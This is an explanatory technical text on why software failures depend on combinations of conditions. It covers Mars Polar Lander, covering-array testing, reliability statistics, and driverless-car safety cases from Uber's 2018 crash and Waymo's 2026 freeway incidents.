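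Changing one factor at a time works best for locating a fault that has already appeared, with the failing state as the baseline. If the ten-factor system fails with everything on, the engineer can switch off each factor in turn. The failure will disappear only when factor 3 or factor 7 is off, so ten runs are enough to identify both. The method does not work if two separate sets of conditions are present and each is enough to cause the outcome, like the lightning and the cigarette in Mackie's barn, because removing one condition leaves the other set intact.

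### Mars Polar Lander

NASA never heard from Mars Polar Lander after it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so the cause is an inference. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from a review board at the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, lists seven plausible failures, including a damaged heat shield and a landing site too rough to survive. But the board had little doubt that the software had shut off the descent engines too early. JPL reconstructed the sequence from the code:

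1. The software read a touchdown sensor in each leg every 10 milliseconds during the descent. Two "on" readings in a row set a flag that meant the leg had touched the ground.
2. At about 1,500 metres the legs unfolded, and the jolt briefly switched the sensors on. In tests these signals lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two "on" readings, and one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes did.
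3. The signal ended, but the flag stayed set because the program had no line to clear it.
4. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck on. By then they were all off, so they passed. The software then enabled the engine shut-off, found the flag still set, and cut the engines.

The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. A sensor that stayed on permanently would have been harmless, because the check at 40 metres would have rejected it. Engineers had tested that case, which gave them some confidence in the software, but they never tested a brief signal.

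The contractor, Lockheed Martin, had tested each part of the landing system, and the review board rated the leg deployment tests as adequate. The fault could appear in a ground test only if the legs unfolded while the sensors were working and the touchdown software was running.

| Occasion | Legs unfold | Sensors work | Software runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg test, 16 June 1997 | Yes | Yes | No | Brief false signal |
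| Full test, 4 June 1998 | Yes | No, wiring error | Yes | No signal |
| Retest after rewiring | No, technicians pushed up the footpads | Yes | Yes | Touchdown detected |
| Flight, 3 December 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Engines cut off at 40 metres (probable)** |

Every pair of these conditions occurred in some test, but no test included all three. So a programme that covered every pair could still have missed the fault. The engineers did not repeat the leg deployment after correcting the wiring. JPL thinks repeating it might have exposed the fault.

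Software engineers also missed the problem when they reviewed the touchdown code two weeks after the 1997 leg test. They did not consider the false signal, and the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about it, was not there.

As Leveson stresses, the software met its own specification but not the system requirements from which engineers had derived that specification. One requirement barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground, partly to guard against brief false signals. The engineers left this requirement out of the software specification, so nobody tested for it.

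An engineer found the flaw by accident in January 2000, during a test of NASA's similar 2001 lander. The engineer pressed too early on the button that simulates touchdown, then let go, and the engines later shut off ahead of time. Spaceflight Now reported that the touchdown sensors tripped in four of five leg deployments on the 2001 lander, and that each of those four would have destroyed the spacecraft in flight.

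## How many conditions does a software failure need, and how can tests cover them?

The fault that probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander needed three conditions at once, so even tests of every pair of them could have missed it. In principle, a fault can need any number of conditions. If software failures usually need only two or three, a short list of well-chosen tests can include most of the combinations that matter. Testers could do little if failures usually needed ten or fifteen, because nobody can try every combination of that many.

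### Counting the conditions in real failures

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) read 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and counted the conditions needed to reproduce each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, that failure needs two conditions. They compared their results with earlier counts.

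One of those earlier counts covered 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices over 15 years, but only 109 of the recalls came with enough detail to count the conditions. Testing all pairs of settings could have exposed the flaw in all but three of those 109 (97%), and those three needed more than two conditions. In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) reviewed 194 bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and 171 for the Apache web server. None of the bugs they could classify needed more than six conditions.

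*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, puts these results in one table and adds two more. The percentages are cumulative, so the 76 in the browser column means 76% of the browser bugs needed one or two conditions.

| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security | Collision avoidance |
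|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | not reported |
| Up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| Up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| Up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column is not comparable with the others because researchers planted its faults in an aircraft collision-avoidance program. In the other columns, between 17% and 68% of the failures needed only one condition. Changing one factor at a time can find all of these if the tester tries the right levels, but it misses many of the failures that need more than one condition.

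Kuhn and colleagues interpret some famous failures as needing only one condition. The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight in 1996 after its software failed to convert a number. A horizontal velocity higher than that of the previous model, Ariane 4, triggered the error. On the USS Yorktown, an American warship, a zero in one database field made a program divide by zero, which crashed the local network and disabled the ship.

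Their count includes only conditions a tester could vary without changing the program. By Mackie's test, the faulty conversion was also one of the conditions that destroyed Ariane 5, since better software would have handled the speed. But a tester takes the program as given, which makes it part of what Mackie called the causal field. A single test that changed only the speed, to that of the new rocket, could have exposed the fault.

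The number of conditions a failure needs also differs from the number of changes from the normal state. The failure behind the most complex of the medical recalls needed four conditions, listed in *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009): the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged, and the battery was charged. The last two sound like the normal state, so a tester who started there would have needed only two changes, but changing one factor at a time would still have missed the fault.

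### The interaction rule

One or two factors are enough to trigger most software failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. The proportions vary a lot. Among 3,045 reported denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable, 93% needed only one condition and none needed more than three. For the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, testing all pairs of values found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of those in the software's engine and interface.

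Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that the pattern comes from the way people write programs. At a branch, a program checks a condition to decide what to do next. Of 7,685 branches in aircraft software, 74% checked one variable and 98% checked no more than three. A smaller share of the failures in their table, 17% to 68%, needed only one condition, partly because branches can be nested. In the guide's example, a program checks whether the pressure is below 10 and, if it is, whether the volume is above 300. Each branch checks one variable, but the program reaches the faulty line only if both conditions are true.

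This explanation gives no reason for a strict upper limit. One of the aircraft branches checked 19 variables, and nested branches can together check more.

Failures in the medical devices, which were already on the market, took fewer conditions to trigger than those in the browser or server, which were still in development. Kuhn and colleagues had expected the opposite, because testing and use should remove the faults that are easy to trigger. The devices also ran smaller programs, so the comparison does not settle whether the faults that remain after testing and use need more conditions.

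### Six tests for ten switches

A covering array is a list of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. It can be short because each test includes many combinations. A single test of ten factors contains 45 pairs of settings, one for each pair of factors.

Six tests can cover all 180 settings of the pairs formed by the previous section's ten on/off factors. Every factor is off in the first test. Each factor is then on in three of the other five tests, with a different set of three for each factor. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five, so each factor gets its own set.

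| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | on | on | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | on | on | on | – | – | – | on | on | on | – |
| 4 | on | – | – | on | on | – | on | on | – | on |
| 5 | – | on | – | on | – | on | on | – | on | on |
| 6 | – | – | on | – | on | on | – | on | on | on |

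To see that this works, pick any two factors:

- Both are off in test 1.
- Both are on in at least one test, because two groups of three cannot fit into five tests without overlapping.
- Each is on at least once while the other is off, because the two groups are the same size but not identical.

The 11 one-factor-at-a-time tests missed the fault that occurs when factors 3 and 7 are both on, but test 3 of these six finds it. The failure alone does not show which settings caused it, but testers can identify them by changing one factor at a time from test 3.

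Covering every pair of settings among ten on/off factors takes at least six tests, because five tests can cover only four factors. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which mathematicians worked out in the 1970s. The largest number of on/off factors whose pairs N tests can cover is the number of ways to choose N/2 items (rounded up) from N − 1. Six tests can therefore cover up to 10 factors, seven can cover 15, and ten can cover 126.

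The six tests cover 660 of the 960 possible settings of three factors, compared with 480 for the 11 one-factor tests. They would miss a fault that needs factors 1 and 2 on and factor 3 off, because factors 1 and 2 are on together only in tests 2 and 3, and factor 3 is on in both. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues print a different array that covers all 960 settings in 13 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 needed to try every combination.

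### How the number of tests grows

Twenty factors with ten levels each have 48,450,000 four-way combinations. Each test contains 4,845 of them, so 10,000 tests would cover them all if no combination were repeated. In general, t factors with v levels each have vᵗ joint settings, and one test can cover only one of these, so a covering array of t-way combinations needs at least vᵗ tests.

Repeats are unavoidable in most cases, so real arrays are larger. For large numbers of factors, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

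**vᵗ × log n**

where n is the number of factors. Lei, Kacker and colleagues (2007), in *IPOG*, generated arrays for ten factors with five levels each:

| Combinations covered | Lower limit (5ᵗ) | Tests generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 25 | 48 |
| 3-way | 125 | 308 |
| 4-way | 625 | 1,843 |
| 5-way | 3,125 | 10,119 |
| 6-way | 15,625 | 50,920 |

Each increase of one in t multiplies the number of tests by five or six, but the 6-way array still contains only about 0.5% of the 9,765,625 possible settings.

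Adding levels also greatly increases the number of tests. With ten factors and 4-way coverage, going from two levels to ten increased it from 46 to 28,985. Adding factors increases it much less. NIST advises testers to keep to fewer than about ten levels per factor but sees no problem with hundreds of factors, and has produced test sets for more than 2,000.

Real systems also have combinations that cannot occur. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 36 configurations, made from three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One browser does not work with Linux over a local network, which rules out two configurations. Nine tests cover every allowed pair. The restriction is easy to work around in this small example, but in general such restrictions make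 the shortest list of tests much harder to find. Serra and colleagues explain that forbidding some pairs of on/off settings turns an easy problem into an NP-hard one, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Building an array with IPOG

The construction for on/off switches works only for pairs and only with two levels. IPOG, the algorithm that Lei and colleagues published, works for any t and any number of levels. It adds one factor at a time:

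1. Put the factors in any order and write down every combination of the first t.
2. Take the next factor and list all the t-way combinations that include it.
3. Extend each existing test with a level of the new factor, always choosing the level that covers the most combinations still on the list. Cross these off. The authors call this horizontal growth.
4. For each combination left on the list, fill in a blank in an existing test if one fits. Otherwise, add a test that contains the combination and leaves the other entries blank. This is vertical growth.
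5. Repeat from step 2 until every factor is in.

*Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, a set of slides on the pairwise version of the method, gives a small example with two factors that have two levels each and a third that has three. For a phone app, these could be the network (Wi-Fi or mobile), the battery (charged or low) and the language (English, Arabic or Japanese).

| Test | Network | Battery | Language | Added in |
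|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wi-Fi | Charged | English | Horizontal growth |
| 2 | Wi-Fi | Low | Arabic | Horizontal growth |
| 3 | Mobile | Charged | Japanese | Horizontal growth |
| 4 | Mobile | Low | English | Horizontal growth |
| 5 | Mobile | Charged | Arabic | Vertical growth |
| 6 | Wi-Fi | Low | Japanese | Vertical growth |

The algorithm starts with the four combinations of network and battery. Adding the language creates 12 new pairs. In test 1, any language would cover two new pairs, so the algorithm picks the first, English. In test 2, English would cover only one new pair because test 1 already combines it with Wi-Fi, so the algorithm picks Arabic. The first four tests cover eight of the 12 pairs.

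The other four pairs are mobile with Arabic, charged with Arabic, Wi-Fi with Japanese, and low battery with Japanese. The algorithm adds test 5 to cover mobile with Arabic, leaving the battery blank, and then fills the blank with "charged" to cover the second pair. Test 6 covers the two Japanese pairs in the same way. Six tests is also the minimum here, because two networks and three languages make six pairs and each test covers only one of them.

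IPOG does not always find the smallest test set, because it never revises a choice. In Lei and colleagues' example, with 3-way coverage of three on/off factors and one factor with three levels, it produces 14 tests although 12 are enough. But other generators can do much worse. For the 12 inputs of the collision-avoidance program, IPOG covered all 6-way combinations with 10,919 tests in about a minute. Another tool took three and a half hours and produced 1,070,048 tests, more than twice the 460,800 possible settings of all 12 inputs.

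### Are covering arrays better than random tests?

It is much easier to pick settings at random than to build an array. Suppose a fault needs four particular settings, each of them one of ten levels. A random test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing all four, so the chance that N random tests find the fault is

**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ**

The chance that random tests include the fault's four settings together reaches 95% at about 30,000 tests. Kuhn and colleagues estimated that around 20,000 tests might cover every 4-way combination of 20 such factors. Tests with that coverage would be certain to include the fault's four settings, and a third fewer would be needed.

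Their estimate was too optimistic for later tools. When Kuhn, Kacker and Lei generated the array with NIST's program ACTS, it had 48,374 tests. The same number of random tests covers 99.2% of the combinations, so for a single fault of this kind, the array raises the chance of detection from 99.2% to 100%.

The gap widens with more faults. If there are ten independent faults like this one, the chance that the random tests find them all is 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%. Covering every combination at random takes far more tests, 157,390 in the guide's trial.

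Arrays have a clearer advantage when the aim is to cover pairs. For ten factors with ten levels each, ACTS needed 172 tests to cover every pair, while 172 random tests cover only about 82% of them. But a compact array can be worse than random tests at covering larger combinations. In one of the guide's examples, a pairwise array covered 43% of the 4-way settings and the same number of random tests covered 50%, so the random tests would be the better choice against a fault that needs four conditions. As a compromise for very large problems, the guide suggests generating random tests, measuring which combinations they cover, and adding tests for the missing ones.

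Many testers use neither method and choose their tests by hand. In each of ten projects at six companies, two small teams tested the same application at the same time, one by its usual methods and the other with a tool that generated pairwise tests. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues report that the pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more in total. Justin Hunter, the co-author who ran the comparison, by then headed a company that sells such a tool. No team used random tests, so the trial cannot show whether the benefit came from covering every pair or just from more varied settings.

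In a broader study that did not rely on human teams, Qin and colleagues measured 295,624 sets of tests on eight open-source projects and compared more than ten ways of predicting how many faults a set would detect. The share of possible combinations that a set covered was a valid predictor. This supports covering combinations as a goal, whether the tests come from an array or from a random generator.

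### Is six really the limit?

NIST researchers report that they have not seen a failure that involved more than six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that this does not guarantee finding every defect. Testing all t-way combinations is enough if no fault needs more than t conditions and the tests include the right values for each factor, but nobody can know in advance whether this is true of a program.

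The figure of six also rests on very few bugs. Going by Kuhn and Reilly's percentages, about six server bugs and one browser bug were counted as needing six conditions. Even these may have needed fewer, because the server reports often listed a whole set of configuration settings, some of which may have been irrelevant.

A more serious problem biases the count the other way, toward fewer conditions. A bug enters a database only after someone has found it, and the browser sample contained only critical bugs that developers had verified and fixed. A failure that needs eight conditions occurs rarely and is hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to appear in the sample. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that people may have been finding the easier bugs. The medical sample has a similar weakness, since two-thirds of the recalls lacked the necessary detail and some of those may have been the hardest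 to explain.

One way around this problem is to test every configuration. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, did so for JHipster, a program that generates web applications from the user's choice of database, login method and other options. After eight person-months of preparation, they built and ran all 26,257 configurations on 80 machines over four nights. Of these, 35.7% failed. Six interactions accounted for most of the failures, and none involved more than four options. For this program, at least, the low number of options per failure does not come from a biased sample of bug reports.

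JHipster's developers routinely tested 12 configurations, which missed these faults, and users and developers took several weeks to find and fix them. Twelve configurations chosen at random would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one that failed. This comparison is a little unfair to the developers, who had presumably already fixed whatever their 12 configurations exposed. But a fixed list finds fewer new faults the longer a team uses it, which is a reason to vary the tests.

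Other researchers have found the same general pattern, but with some faults that need more than six conditions. Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, collected 135 known faults from 24 C programs. Some came from tools that analyse all configurations together, which can find a fault without happening to test the rare combination that triggers it. Setting one or two options was enough to expose almost 84% of the faults, but some needed as many as seven.

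One of their examples also shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether testing finds a fault. Libpng, a library for handling images, fails to compile if one option is on and another is off. Testing with all options on and then with all options off misses this fault, although it depends on only two options. Switching on one option at a time from an all-off baseline finds it, because the other option is already off.

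There is also some doubt about what these counts measure, because a bug report can list more conditions than the fault needs. Garvin and Cohen (2011), in *Feature Interaction Faults Revisited*, examined the code behind hundreds of faults in two open-source systems. Of the 28 that looked like interaction faults, only three came from an interaction between features. The other 25 had appeared under particular configurations, but testers could have found them without testing interactions. Combined tests are still useful, because varying the configuration made those 25 faults easier to expose.

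The interaction rule is therefore a good reason to test combinations of more than two conditions. Testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, according to the NIST guide. The rule is weaker support for stopping at combinations of six in a system where a single missed combination could kill someone.

### What a covering array leaves out

An array covers only the factors and levels that testers list. Many quantities, such as pressure or speed, can take any value in a range, so testers divide the range into groups and try one value from each. This works if the program treats all the values in a group alike. For the program that fails when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, a tester might count every volume over 200 as "high" and use 250 to represent the group. Even a perfect array would then miss the fault. Similarly, tests using only speeds from Ariane 4 flights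 would not have revealed what was wrong with Ariane 5, whatever other factors they combined with those speeds.

Choosing the factors is harder still, because a tester has to guess beforehand which conditions matter, while investigators can identify them after a failure. Some of the hardest bugs depend on conditions other than inputs, such as which other programs are running. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, found that these bugs tend to need more conditions than simple bugs do. They think that testing combinations can find them with high assurance, but only if these indirect factors are present during the test.

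Ordinary covering arrays also ignore the order of events, so Kuhn and Reilly thought the arrays would not work for most software that depends on sequences. NIST has since developed sequence covering arrays, which test events in different orders. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but two tests, one in any order and one in the reverse order, are enough to put every event both before and after every other. Testing every order of each group of three events takes at least six tests, because three events have six possible orders.

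A test that puts events in the right order may still miss a fault that depends on exact timing, as the Therac-25's did. Mars Pathfinder also had a timing-dependent fault, in which a complex series of events left critical processes on the spacecraft waiting for each other. A tester can add the delay between two events as a factor, but has to suspect that the delay matters and choose suitable lengths to test.

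A covering array supplies the settings for each test but not the correct result. Testers call this the oracle problem. With 13 tests, a person can work out the right answers by hand, but with 48,374, a program has to check the results. The simplest check is whether the software crashes, which misses any fault that gives a wrong answer without crashing.

A better method is to write assertions, which are statements in the code that must be true whenever the program reaches them. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei give the example of a cash machine, where an assertion checks that a withdrawal will not take the customer below the permitted balance just before the program subtracts it. With 11 inputs, each with two or four possible values, there are 262,144 possible combinations of values, but a few hundred tests can cover all the 3-way combinations, and the assertions check the program during every test. In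 a project on smart cards, this approach found 80% to 90% of the errors.

Assertions can also miss failures. If a bug keeps the program from reaching an assertion, the test may appear to pass. An assertion can also check only requirements that someone has written down. Mars Polar Lander's software specification lacked the rule against using early sensor signals. If the engineers had based their assertions on that specification, the software could have shut off the engines at 40 metres in a test with all three fatal conditions and still passed every check.

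## How much testing would show that a rare combination is safe?

A team can catch combinations that nobody thought to include in a covering array by running the whole system under realistic conditions and waiting for them to occur by chance. Rarer combinations usually take longer to appear.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability p and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants n to be large enough that a system with a failure rate of p or worse has at most a 5% chance of getting through:

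**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p**

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,700 in total. The first figure comes from the approximation 3/p, where p is the failure rate the team wants to rule out. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

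Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with too high a failure rate would have failed the test at least 95% of the time, not that this system has a 95% chance of being good enough.

A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Testing would have to run for three billion hours without a failure to show this, or about 340,000 years of operation.

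Quite ordinary conditions can produce a combination that rare. Suppose each of three conditions is present in one hour out of 1,000, independently of the others, and the system fails only when all three coincide. On a machine that runs day and night:

| Conditions present together | Share of hours | How often |
|---|---|---|
| One particular condition | 1 in 1,000 | Every six weeks |
| Two particular conditions | 1 in a million | Every 114 years |
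| All three | 1 in a billion | Every 114,000 years |

The operators would meet each condition several times a year and learn that it is harmless. (Conditions that share a cause, like the broken safeguards at Bhopal, coincide more often than this.)

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined ways to shorten the test, such as running many copies of the system at once. If a system is allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, 10,000 copies would still take 114 years on average to produce a single failure, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

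Another approach is to extrapolate from the bugs that testers have already removed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first bug was removed and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the team would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. (This matches the earlier figure by coincidence.) Testing redundant programs separately and multiplying their failure rates does not help either, because a century of testing could easily miss the rare errors the programs make together.

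### When the combination is known

The test becomes much shorter once someone names the combination, because the testers can then create it on purpose:

**accident rate = rate of the combination × chance of an accident when it occurs**

Suppose a combination arises once in a million hours and the target is at most one accident per billion hours. To meet the target, the system can fail in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with the combination, and 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would show that it does. At six minutes each, the staged encounters would take 300 hours, while waiting for 3,000 to arise in normal operation would take about 340,000 years.

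This result covers only one combination, and it depends on the estimate that the combination arises once in a million hours. If it arises once in 10,000 hours, the accident rate could be 100 times the target even after the same 3,000 successes.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, so it seems unfair to judge a system by its test hours alone. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much prior knowledge can contribute. They began with an observer who has no opinion about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another s hours is

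**t / (t + s)**

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of a million is about 0.1%.

The authors concede that such ignorance is unrealistic, so they also worked backwards. They calculated what an observer must have believed beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the observer already put the chance at 45.8%, so the test added only about four percentage points.

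One source of that confidence is the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded in all of its n previous uses, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the new product misses its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

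Mechanical engineers can also rely on safety margins, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. Software has no comparable margin, because its failures come from "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of fault, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. Like an assertion, a proof cannot reveal a requirement that engineers left out of the specification, as they did with Mars Polar Lander.

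Several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judge the combined evidence far too weak to establish a rate of one failure per billion hours. They suggest designing the larger system so that it does not need such reliable software. For example, guidelines for British nuclear plants told analysts never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 successful demands would support that figure, and separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. The Therac-20's interlocks provided this kind of protection when its software missed an edit.

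### Rare events in a large fleet

A billion hours sounds like a safe distance away, but a large fleet gets there quickly. These are the prospects for a failure that occurs once per billion hours:

| Use | Hours | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test car, 2,000 hours | 2,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |
| 1,000 aircraft over 30 years | About 100 million | 0.1 | About 10% |
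| A million cars, an hour a day for ten years | 3.65 billion | 3.7 | 97% |

The aircraft estimate is from Littlewood and Strigini, and the other two rows are illustrations. A developer could drive the test car for an entire career without seeing the failure, but several failures should be expected in the fleet of a million cars. If nothing goes wrong, that fleet also accumulates the three billion hours without a failure that the rule of three requires, but with passengers on board.

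### How many miles?

Automated driving is the best-known case. In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe. By the rule of three, 3 divided by the death rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

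Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes one RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer cars about 44, and it takes counts of that size to tell the two rates apart. The paper objects that the estimate relies on a bell curve, which fits poorly when crashes are few.

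When Kalra and Paddock wrote their study, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that autonomous cars were safe before they went on sale.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since driven about 200 times as far. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (Fortune, November 2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are far more common than deaths, so these miles provide a lot of data on them, and the result is good evidence that the cars are safer on average where they drive.

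It is weaker evidence about deaths. The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if no fatal crash occurs, and a single one would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo also changed its software as it accumulated miles, while the rule of three assumes a constant failure rate.

The average is even less informative about any rare situation. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 runs past a freeway construction closure, and that a driverless car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate would rise by only 0.1%, too little to change the 82% figure.

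### Triggering conditions

The average can hide such a situation, so developers have to look for it directly. ISO 21448, the carmakers' standard for dangers that arise without a malfunction, defines two terms for this search. A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in the system's specification or performance. A *triggering condition* is a specific condition of a driving scenario that exposes such a weakness, setting off a reaction in the system that contributes to hazardous behaviour.

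Low sun, for example, is harmless to a car whose camera can handle glare. If the camera cannot, the car may fail to see a pedestrian, and if a pedestrian is there, it may hit her. In the notation of the first section:

**triggering condition AND insufficiency ⇒ hazardous behaviour**
**hazardous behaviour AND surroundings ⇒ accident**

A triggering condition can itself be a combination, such as low sun on a wet road.

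Under the standard, developers classify scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can redesign the system to handle the known hazardous scenarios and test each one many times. The unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with because developers have to find them first and can never be sure that none are left.

### Searching in a simulator

A simulator lets developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios without endangering anyone. A typical search goes like this:

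1. The developers describe a scenario with adjustable quantities, such as the speed of the car, the position of a pedestrian and the amount of light.
2. They choose a measure of danger, for example the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian.
3. A program runs many versions of the scenario, keeps the most dangerous ones, alters them slightly and runs them again.
4. When the car hits something, engineers examine the case and judge whether it could happen on a real road.

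Simulation also lets developers study rare combinations with fewer runs, through a method statisticians call importance sampling. For the three conditions that are each present in one hour out of 1,000, the developers can make each one present in half the simulated runs. All three then coincide in one run out of eight, so 80 runs produce about ten cases. Each condition is now 500 times too common, so the developers recover the true frequency by counting each case as only (1/500)³ of a real one. The result is 1/8 × (1/500)³, which is one in a billion again.

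The search in step 3 works best when danger builds up gradually, because it can then use each near miss to find a worse one. It works badly for an interaction like the Therac-25's, where neither condition does any harm alone, so there are no near misses to guide the search towards the combination.

A more basic limit is that the simulator contains only what its builders put in. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that fast, cheap computers have made very long simulated tests possible. The remaining doubt is whether the test equipment, and the program that decides whether each result is correct, can be trusted. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a condition that matters, only comparing it with real roads can reduce that chance, even after a billion clean runs.

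### The Tempe crash, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

The sensors worked. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her by turns as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. The NTSB found several conditions that mattered:

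| Condition | Its part in the crash |
|---|---|
| She crossed away from a crosswalk | The software made no allowance for pedestrians who did so |
| The classification kept changing | With each change the system discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path |
| Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid reacting to false alarms | The system recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay used up most of that time |
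| Volvo's own automatic braking was off while Uber's system drove | In Volvo's simulations, it would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations |
| The operator was looking at a phone | An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe |

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Under Mackie's test, the operator's inattention has no special status, since the Volvo's brakes would probably have prevented the death too.

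The software's assumptions left out the triggering condition, even though people often cross roads at night away from crosswalks. If a simulator's designers made the same omission and let pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, no number of runs would reveal the problem.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes, 2026

In 2026, Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway construction, a situation its developers certainly knew about. The company described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

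On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo said this happened because the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

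The first of these is an interaction because steering away from a hazard is normally right and is dangerous only when the space the car steers into is closed. A car could pass a test of hazard avoidance on an open freeway and a test of cone recognition in light traffic without either test revealing this danger.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down near them. Freeway rides began to resume on 25 June. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

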